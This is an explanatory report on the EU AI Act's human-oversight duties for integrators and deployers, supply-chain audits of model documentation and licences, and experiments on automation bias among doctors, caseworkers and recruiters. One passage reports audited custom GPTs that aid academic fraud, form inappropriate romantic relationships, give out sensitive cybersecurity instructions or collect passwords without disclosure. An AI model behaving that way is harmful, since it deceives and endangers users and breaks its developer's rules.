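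In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The integrator should therefore consider the possibility that an employer's AI agent will send rejection letters before anyone has looked at the ranking.

Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. It doesn't specify how long a review should take, and Article 26 lets employers decide how to organise their resources to carry out the oversight measures. An integrator's instructions can require a recruiter to read every CV the tool rejects, but an employer can still give one recruiter 400 of them in an afternoon.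 A regulator might say that this recruiter lacks the "necessary support", but the Act doesn't limit how many CVs an employer can give one person.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. The true figure would probably be higher, because two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake. Legislators could write this rule because they knew how the systems would be used. EU or national lawmakers can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

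The Act allows conditional instructions. Its definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. The integrator could state that its tool is only for employers whose recruiters can open the original CVs and who have run a trial on their own vacancies. An employer that skipped the trial would be using the tool outside its intended purpose. The integrator would still have to plan for this as foreseeable misuse.

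### What the upstream developer must tell the integrator

Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, the architecture, the licence, the input and output formats, and information about the training data. The developer must also describe the technical means needed for integration, such as instructions for use.

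The list doesn't include human oversight or the results of the developer's tests. The developer must document those results for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and for national authorities, which receive them on request. An integrator could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without test results, but it would have to rely on the general duty in Article 53.

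Even with good test results from the developer, the integrator would still have a lot to find out. Suppose 1,000 well-qualified people apply for jobs through the CV-sorting tool, and 100 of them have a long gap in their employment history. The tool wrongly rejects 5% of those without a gap, which is 45 people, and 20% of those with one, which is 20 people. The overall rate of 6.5% looks tolerable unless the two groups are compared. If the integrator tests for gaps, it can tell recruiters to reread every rejected CV that has one. The developer could hardly have written that instruction, because the pattern depends on the integrator's prompt and the jobs on offer.

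The integrator must also decide whether recruiters see the tool's score before they read a CV, what reasons the tool displays, and whether recruiters can move an applicant up the list without asking a manager. Article 13 requires the integrator to describe its oversight measures, but the Act does not specify which design works best.

Developers of some open-source models don't have to provide this documentation. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable or influential ones. An integrator that builds a high-risk product on an exempt model has the same oversight duties as any other integrator, but less help in meeting them. But it can run any tests it likes on its own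 copy of the model, which won't change unless the integrator changes it.

### When someone changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company that modifies the intended purpose of an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk takes over the duties of a provider. This rule covers general-purpose systems such as chatbots. A 30-person firm that adapts a general chatbot to rank its job applicants could have to manage the risks, design the oversight and write the instructions for its own staff. It is not entirely clear whether pasting 80 CVs into a chatbot and asking for the best five "modifies" its intended purpose. If it does, many small employers could become providers without realising it.

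The company that first supplied the system must help the new provider. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, this help can include technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This is close to what an integrator needs to design human review, and much more useful than the minimum list in Annex XII. But the original supplier has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a firm that ignores this prohibition is not entitled to help with its oversight.

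Under a separate rule, companies that supply models or other components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added AI models to this rule by name. An integrator could use the rule to ask for error rates on its type of task and for notice before the developer replaces the model. A small integrator on standard terms may get little of this, although the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms that it could cite in negotiations.

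This rule exempts open-source components, but not general-purpose models. The developer of an open-weight model may therefore need a written agreement with companies it has never heard of. A practical solution might be a public document that integrators accept when they download the model, but the Act doesn't specify whether that is enough.

### Systems presented as suitable for almost anything

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would make it risky for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant to claim that it has no particular purpose in mind. Under paragraph 12, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the company presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its application or exclude those uses, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

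The paragraph covers contracts, usage policies and marketing as well as technical documents. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not keep a system from being high-risk if the developer's examples or sales materials promote that use. For example, if the terms prohibit using the system for recruitment but the website shows a manager ranking applicants with it, the system is high-risk and the developer has to design the oversight.

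Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review hiring recommendations, so it permits them. On a plain reading of paragraph 12, this instruction is evidence that recruitment is an intended use of a chatbot covered by the policy. A developer could respond by banning recruitment in all its materials and deleting the instruction, but customers who ignored the ban would then have no guidance on review. This would be a poor result for a law meant to improve oversight. The final guidelines could avoid it by stating that a precautionary instruction does not by itself make a use intended.

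Two reasonable arguments weigh against reading the paragraph broadly. Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that have not been classified as high-risk, so legislators evidently expected some to remain outside that category. The Act also distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its foreseeable misuse, whereas the draft lets foreseeability help decide what the provider intended. However, a company that markets its assistant for every kind of office work will earn money from recruiters whether or not it mentions them, so it seems fair to expect the company to do more than leave oversight to the recruiters.

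Under the broad reading, the developer of a general assistant would have to plan oversight for recruitment, exam marking, credit and every other use on the list that it had not excluded. It would still not know the working conditions, so it would probably have to write conditional instructions and supply tools for testing reviewers. The draft concerns AI systems, such as a chatbot with an interface, so a developer that only sells access to a model for others to build on would mainly have the documentation duties described above.

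Commentators differ in how much weight they give the draft guidelines. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, considers them non-binding but a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems, and expects national authorities to follow them. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, advises that a company whose classification contradicts them will need a file setting out its reasons. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) emphasises that the text was still open to change. It also warns that the draft reads the test for regulated products broadly, and that an exemption for some uses on the Annex III list may be narrower than many providers expect. On any of these views, a cautious company with a general assistant would assume that its silence about high-risk uses will count against it.

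The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the European Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In the draft, the Commission also promised separate guidelines on Article 25, which matter at least as much here because they should explain when a customer's new use makes the customer a provider. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of either point.

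### Why a human reviewer doesn't change the classification

Under the Commission's draft, human involvement does not by itself change a system's classification. A company's CV-sorting tool could therefore still be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

A promise of human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because oversight is one of the duties the Act imposes on systems in that category. If a promise were enough, the company would no longer have to make the oversight effective, train anyone or explain the tool's limits. A recruiter could then approve every ranking without reading it, and the safeguards against this would not apply. Article 14 also covers automation bias, "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, so such systems are plainly meant to be high-risk.

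The exemption that Osborne Clarke mentions keeps a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. A company that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system.

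The exemption for preparatory work has the same weakness as Anthropic's exclusion for internal summaries, because a tool that only summarises CVs can leave out a qualification.

### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, postponed them that July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

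| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Upstream developers will have owed integrators documentation for 28 months before the integrators' own duties for recruitment tools begin. Integrators could use that time to find out what the documentation lacks, but they have less reason to press for the missing information until their duties take effect.

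The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one standard by then, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Integrators therefore had no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow.

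Systems already on the market when the duties begin need not meet them until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether replacing the general-purpose model inside a product counts as a significant change. It probably should, because earlier trial results may not hold for the new model. But if every replacement counted, integrators would have a reason to keep an older, less accurate model.

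### Checking whether oversight complies

A regulator can more easily check whether a CV-sorting tool has an override button than whether recruiters notice the tool's mistakes. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, and experiments with people in realistic conditions, which are expensive and have to fit the context. They also ask when a change to the system or its setting should require a new test.

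The Act doesn't clearly settle this choice. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which suggests that results matter. But the thresholds in Article 9 apply to tests of the system, so an integrator could meet them without measuring how the system and a reviewer perform together. A sensible compromise would be a checklist for everyone and a mandatory trial with planted errors where a missed error could lead to someone losing a job or a home. The integrator could run the first trial, and large employers could repeat it with their own staff.

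Deployers may not expect to do any of this. A practitioner who helps them prepare for the Act writes for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that many treat compliance as the vendor's job. The practitioner also repeatedly found gaps in deployers' evidence of how they use and monitor their systems. This is one person's experience with clients, so it doesn't show how common these problems are, but both are plausible results of a law in which the integrator designs the oversight and someone else must carry it out.

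### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, put a similar duty on developers of high-risk AI systems. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about things such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. Developers had to give deployers documentation on how the system should and should not be used, and how an individual should monitor it when it contributes to such a decision.

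This required an oversight instruction more directly than anything in Annex XII. The law also required developers to describe foreseeable uses and known harmful ones. But it was mainly about discrimination, and a developer who didn't know the deployer's caseload or staff could have satisfied the monitoring requirement with a paragraph of general advice.

Colorado also treated usage policies differently from the Commission's draft. In Colorado, a chatbot that gave consumers information could stay outside the high-risk category if it was subject to a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Under the Commission's draft, such a policy would help a developer little if the developer's marketing contradicted it.

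Colorado's 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, after failing to agree on more extensive changes, the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026 and planned to revisit it. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of how to draft such a duty, but not as a guide to what Colorado now requires.

### Regulating integrators directly

The EU already regulates integrators that build high-risk systems, because they are the providers of those systems. Elsewhere, the regulation of downstream developers is less settled. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* considers three approaches to companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify models. Governments could impose duties on these companies directly, require upstream developers to limit what others can do to their models, or rely on softer tools such as voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules. According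 to the paper, duties on upstream developers will probably be necessary, and direct regulation of downstream companies may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

For human oversight, the case for regulating integrators directly seems stronger than that. An upstream developer can make a model's safety features harder to remove, but it can't decide whether a recruiter sees the original CV. The integrator can make the CV visible, often with little effort if it is still designing the screen.

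The main objection is that there are too many companies to inspect. If an inspector needed ten working days to examine one integrator's oversight, examining 1,000 integrators would take about 45 inspectors a year. A regulator could start with the products that affect the most people and let smaller integrators use a standard test. It would also need power over upstream developers, since an integrator can't be expected to warn recruiters about a failure that the developer found but did not disclose.

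## Audits of whether instructions are passed on and followed

An oversight instruction can only protect people if the developer writes it down, the integrator passes it on and the deployer acts on it. If 80% of instructions survived each step, only 51% would survive all three. Researchers have audited parts of this chain, mostly by comparing public documents, but their samples differ too much for anyone to multiply the results into an overall rate. Most of the audits also traced something simpler than an oversight instruction, such as a licence or a list of a model's limitations.

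### What developers write down

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and can describe them in model cards. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) searched the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 of about 75,000 models. About 74% of the cards had a section on how the developer trained the model, but only 17.4% had one on its limitations. Among the 100 most popular models, 39% had a limitations section.

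A section on limitations doesn't necessarily warn against a use. Only 11.6% of these sections, in roughly 650 cards or 2% of the total, contained a disclaimer, for example that the model was not a clinical diagnostic tool. Disclaimers were much more common for popular models, appearing in about 35 of the top 100 cards. Since models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, a typical download probably came with better documentation than a typical model.

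More recent surveys also found gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that roughly 60% listed uses the developer considered out of scope. The sample was small and the method different, so this figure is not good evidence of improvement. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites studies in which the sections on intended use and limitations varied widely from card to card.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. People apparently take some notice of documentation when they choose a model, but downloads can't show whether they respected the limits it described. Forty minutes is also enough time to summarise what is already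 known about a model, but not to test how it fails.

Large AI developers publish their usage rules but very little that would show whether the rules work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. All 13 stated which uses they permit and prohibit. On average, the companies earned 69% of the points for their usage policies, but only 25% for data on how customers use their models and 29% for information on the models' impact.

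Some developers may not know how their models are used. IBM and the AI company Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. The index can give a company credit for admitting such a gap, so a good score for usage data doesn't always mean that the company has the data.

None of the index's 100 disclosures specifically concerns when a customer's staff should check an output. The "oversight mechanism" item covers whether some body reviews the model before its release. The index is therefore good evidence that large developers write usage policies, but not that those policies give reviewers usable instructions.

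### What the makers of AI agents document

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for built-in controls in the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. They sought eight safety-related facts about each agent, 240 in total, and found no public information on 135 of them.

Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they could act without supervision. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Suppose a company runs 12 agents and notices that one is sending customers the wrong letters. If stopping it means stopping the other 11, the person in charge may well let it run until the end of the day.

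Approval steps also varied. Three coding tools asked for confirmation before they edited files or ran commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Perplexity's Comet browser gave users little chance to intervene once it started a task. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires approval for its Breeze agents' actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

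Staufer and colleagues found the usual division of knowledge between HubSpot and its customers. Platforms for building agents mostly offer customers safeguards as optional modules, and generally leave it to customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default on such disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents.

They didn't test the agents, so an undocumented control may still exist and a documented stop button may not work. Only four of the companies gave substantive comments on their entries, and several of these products have probably changed since the end of 2025. But a deployer that has to write a review procedure depends on this documentation, so gaps in it matter even where the controls exist.

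### What reaches the next company

Licences are easier to trace than most instructions because they are usually files with standard names. Some restrict how people may use a model and require anyone who redistributes it to pass the terms on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked what happened to such terms when programmers built applications. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models from Hugging Face. They analysed the code for commands that load a model, to exclude projects that only mentioned one in a comment.

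The researchers could classify both licences in 362,424 links between a model and an application. By their rules, the application broke the model's licence in 35.5% of these links. In most of the violations, the model had an AI-specific licence, often with limits on use, and the application's licence dropped those limits. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences also had an AI-specific licence.

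The result depends heavily on what counts as a violation. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing tables of licence compatibility to the same stage, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue that the older tables miss the restrictions in AI licences, which seems right. But their own figure may be too high, because an application that loads a model by name typically downloads it from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed, so the programmer may not have redistributed the model at all. The audit is strong evidence that the terms aren't passed on with the application and weaker evidence that programmers broke the law. Either way, someone who uses the application and never visits Hugging Face is unlikely to see the terms.

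The losses seem smaller when one developer adapts another's model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In about 320,000 pairs of an original and an adapted model, the licence changed in only 15%. When it changed, it usually became more permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on an adapted version to include the agreement. When adapted versions of Gemma had a different licence, it was most often one of two standard licences that contain no such limits.

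Documentation shrank more consistently. An adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the original's, and about 30% of adapted models had cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. A short card may link to the original, so its length doesn't show how many warnings were lost. Even a perfect copy of the original card could mislead, because adapting a model can change the errors it makes. For example, training a general model on court judgments may make it better at legal vocabulary but also more likely to invent a case, a risk the original card could not have covered.

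Programmers often fail to pass on even simple terms. The MIT licence and similar licences require people only to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that only 5.75% of applications built on models that supplied both had kept the model's notice. Copying a notice takes a few seconds and no judgement, whereas having a qualified person check every output takes far more work. An instruction to do so would probably fare no better if it depended on the same voluntary copying.

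These findings may not apply to commercial integrators. Many GitHub projects are the work of individuals with no lawyers or paying customers, whereas a company that sells software to hospitals has reasons to read its contracts. Most integrators that use a hosted model also accept the developer's terms directly, but public code doesn't show whether they then tell their own customers about the terms.

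### Whether custom chatbots follow OpenAI's rules

OpenAI lets customers configure their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, and offer them to the public in its GPT Store. Anyone who does so becomes a small-scale integrator and must follow OpenAI's usage policies. According to OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026), an audit led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid found that 58.7% of custom GPTs violated those policies. Some enabled academic fraud, and others formed inappropriate romantic relationships with users or gave out sensitive cybersecurity instructions. Some were removed from the store as a result of the audit.

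The researchers evaluated 782 custom GPTs from three categories closely tied to OpenAI's policies (romance, cybersecurity and academic work), so their evidence doesn't support a headline about custom GPTs in general. The violation rate is probably much lower among recipe helpers and travel planners. The researchers also found that some of the violating behaviour came from the underlying models, so a violation doesn't always mean that an integrator ignored the rules. For example, if ordinary ChatGPT will write a student's essay on request, a custom GPT for planning essays may do the same, even if the person who configured it never intended that.

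Other audits checked whether custom GPTs tell users what happens to their data. Custom GPTs can send data to outside services through connections that OpenAI calls Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Only 5.8% of the Actions clearly disclosed the data they collected, and several collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibited. *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* covered 5,286 custom GPTs and found that 15% of the privacy policies gave complete disclosure. The two audits used different measures, so the higher figure isn't evidence of progress. Both suggest that integrators often neglect their duty to disclose, even though meeting it takes little more than writing a few accurate paragraphs.

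None of these audits tested whether a qualified person reviewed the output. Researchers can send a custom GPT a prohibited request and read its reply, but they cannot observe human review this way because it happens after the output has left the software.

An auditor could submit test cases to get evidence of what reviewers do, which comparing documents cannot provide. Suppose a regulator sends a lender 30 invented loan applications, each written so that the lender's AI system is likely to misread a particular fact. If the system makes the error in all 30 and staff correct none of them, the regulator can be 95% confident that reviewers catch fewer than 10% of errors of this kind. The regulator would need legal authority or the lender's consent, and the test would have the same limits as any test with planted errors.

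### Whose job integrators think it is

Engineers' views of their own role help explain the gaps. Cen and colleagues summarise interviews in which Widder and Nafus (2023) asked engineers about responsibility for AI systems. Companies build these systems from modules, and engineers tended to accept responsibility only for the modules they controlled directly, so they could ignore harm that appeared elsewhere in the supply chain. This is a sensible way to organise engineering work, since nobody can understand every component, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for human review. A reviewer's work depends on the errors the model makes, the screen the integrator designs and the schedule the employer sets.

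*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the supply chain. Poor records and a lack of common standards make it difficult to trace a failure to one organisation or find out who could fix it. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Staufer and colleagues' finding that platforms leave safeguards to customers, and the experience of the IAPP's practitioner, whose clients often treated compliance as the vendor's job. The vendor and the customer can each assume in good faith that the other is responsible for the review, so nobody does it.

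Interviews can reveal why people leave a task undone, but not how often they do so. Engineers who agree to talk about responsibility may also think about it more than their colleagues do, so the interviews may understate the problem.

Reed and colleagues propose that regulation should divide responsibility according to what each party contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, while the organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. The company that builds an agent platform would be responsible for whether human approval is on by default and whether a single agent can be stopped. A business that switched approval off would be responsible for that decision. Responsibility is harder to divide when the platform makes approval so slow that most customers would reasonably switch it off.

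### What happens after a precise warning

Medicine is a more favourable test of written instructions, because a drug warning can specify the danger, the patients at risk and the dose, and its readers have years of training. Even so, warnings don't always change what those readers do.

Domperidone, a drug for nausea and vomiting, can disturb the heart's rhythm. Canada's drug regulator, Health Canada, issued a warning about the drug in 2012. *Domperidone Prescribing Practices Exposed Patients to Cardiac Risk* compares prescriptions at one Canadian hospital centre in 2005 with those from soon after the warning.

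| Prescribing at the Canadian centre | 2005 | 2012, after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Drug prescribed for a non-approved purpose | 84.8% | 58.2% |
| High dose prescribed to patients over 60 | 40.7% | 28.9% |
| Treatment started in hospital | 71.4% | 39.4% |

Domperidone prescribing improved considerably, but more than half was still for purposes the regulator had not approved. Doctors also often combined the drug with others that affect the heart in the same way. They did not routinely assess a patient's heart risk before prescribing it, although they did so more often than in 2005. That assessment is the part of the process most like human review of an AI output, because both take time and usually find nothing wrong.

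A non-approved use isn't necessarily a mistake, since doctors may have good reasons to prescribe a drug for something its label doesn't mention. The study also had no comparison group, and its two periods were seven years apart, so other changes in medical practice could explain part of the improvement.

The change was much larger in South Korea, where the regulator issued a domperidone warning in 2014. *Impact of Safety Warning on Domperidone Prescribing for Geriatric Patients* (Rhew, Han and Oh, 2019) compared national insurance records from before and after the warning. Prescriptions for patients aged 65 or over fell 96%, from 603,962 in 2011 to 24,623 in 2016. Again, other events in those five years may have contributed. The totals also don't measure whether patients did better on whatever they received instead.

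The two cases suggest that a warning may work better when readers can comply by choosing an alternative than when they must add a check to a product they keep using. This is a plausible guess from two studies in different health systems. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug changes a habit once, while a doctor who continues must remember the heart assessment with every new patient. Most oversight instructions for AI require this kind of repeated check. They are also usually less precise than a drug warning, and their readers may have no training in how models fail.

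### When the instructions themselves miss the danger

Perfect compliance would still leave patients exposed to any danger that the instructions omit. A rare danger can remain uncertain for a long time, as it did with cisapride, another stomach drug. *Systematic review*, a survey of the heart risks of drugs of this type, reports that early data on more than 23,000 patients suggested cisapride was remarkably safe. A later study of almost 37,000 patients in the UK and Canada found no clear link with serious heart rhythm disorders, but its results were compatible with anything from a fifth of the normal risk to almost ten times as much as normal. Manufacturers withdrew cisapride worldwide in 2000 because of concerns about its effects on the heart.

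Similarly, an audit would record full compliance by a deployer that follows an AI developer's instructions exactly, even if the developer has missed a serious failure.

*Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* explains that many of the harmful reactions to cisapride occurred in patients who had conditions that predisposed them to heart rhythm disorders or who were taking drugs that interacted with it. A doctor or pharmacist could in principle have identified many of these patients beforehand, so the problem was how to make sure that one did.

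### Making access depend on a completed check

One method was to audit prescriptions. *Effect of drug utilization reviews on the quality of in-hospital prescribing* describes a hospital whose pharmacy department sent its criteria for prescribing cisapride to all doctors and pharmacists in March 1998. The criteria covered the reason for using the drug, the dose, combination therapy and interactions with other drugs. A pharmacist then assessed every cisapride prescription dispensed between 16 March and 24 May, and the department reported the overall pattern on 29 June.

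AI oversight lacks this kind of audit, in which a trained person compares real cases with written criteria. It requires access to the deployer's records, which outside researchers and upstream developers rarely have. It also comes too late for some people. A patient who received a dangerous combination on 16 March would have been at risk for up to 15 weeks before the report appeared. Even later patients would benefit only if doctors read the report and changed what they did.

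A stricter method is to withhold the product until someone has completed the check. After its withdrawal, cisapride remained available in the United States through an investigational programme for patients who met certain criteria. If a doctor forgets to check for a heart condition, the patient still gets a drug that carries only a warning, whereas a programme like this should delay treatment until the patient is shown to meet the criteria. Staff can still complete a form carelessly, and the programme's existence doesn't prove that its checks prevented any deaths.

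An upstream developer could copy this arrangement by turning a conditional instruction into a requirement for access. An integrator could not use the model for recruitment until it had submitted the results of a trial with real reviewers.

The arrangement works less well for AI than for a drug because the developer may not know that a customer is using its model for recruitment, whereas a supplier of cisapride knows what the drug does. An integrator that finds the trial too much trouble can also switch to an open-weight model whose developer requires no check.

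## Experiments on whether human review works

The most common oversight instruction requires a qualified person to review the output. Researchers have tested similar review in many experiments, some of which deliberately included wrong AI advice. Participants caught some of the AI's errors but missed many others, and they also rejected a lot of correct advice.

### Comparing people and AI, alone and together

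*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Hedges' *g* expresses the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

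For oversight, the comparison with the AI alone matters most, because a reviewer is supposed to improve on what the AI would have done anyway. Whether people did so depended on who was better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the studies used the same set-up for several tasks:

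| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People cut the error rate from 27% to 10% on the bird task but raised it to 31% on the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

Anthropic's usage policy requires a reviewer with relevant training or experience, but a person can have both and still be worse than the model at the task. This will probably become more common as models improve. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would do serious harm, but average scores don't measure this.

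Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find and read the studies. In October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also had a comparison with AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

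*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. That gave some reason to hope the problem was disappearing, but the newer analysis makes this less likely, since its studies barely overlap with the older ones. However, the human checks on the AI agents' work were small, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office.

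### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

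Half of the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so it can't rule out that the training helped somewhat. An assistant wrong in half of all cases is much worse than one a hospital would knowingly use.

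Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of decisions in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

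That result is good for AI as an assistant, but less good for human review of AI. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the doctors gave the right final answer in only 31 of those (about 34%). They gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right. If they had accepted every AI answer, their accuracy would have been 87.5%.

The doctors missed more of the AI's errors when the cited sources seemed to support the AI. When a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, so the questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. Exam questions also leave out the patient, whom a doctor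 could normally examine again.

### Benefits advisers

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules of SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked alone. The others saw one suggestion per question from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels between 53% and 100%.

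| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

On the questions that the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion reduced caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. For example, if 75 in 100 caseworkers would have answered correctly alone, only 25 would after seeing a wrong suggestion. These are the errors that an oversight instruction most relies on a qualified person to catch. People who know enough to answer a question can evidently still accept a plausible wrong answer to it.

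The last row of the table shows the opposite problem. Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong because they didn't follow some of its correct suggestions. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". More clients would have received the right answer if the chatbot's advice had gone straight to them.

The experiment's main weakness is that Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. In an office, a caseworker with doubts could check the policy manual, so the experiment probably understates what a good review can achieve. It may be realistic for caseworkers too busy to check the manual.

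### People screening job applicants

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people recruited online chose applicants for interview. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Four of the applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and the other two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers exclude participants who weren't paying attention.

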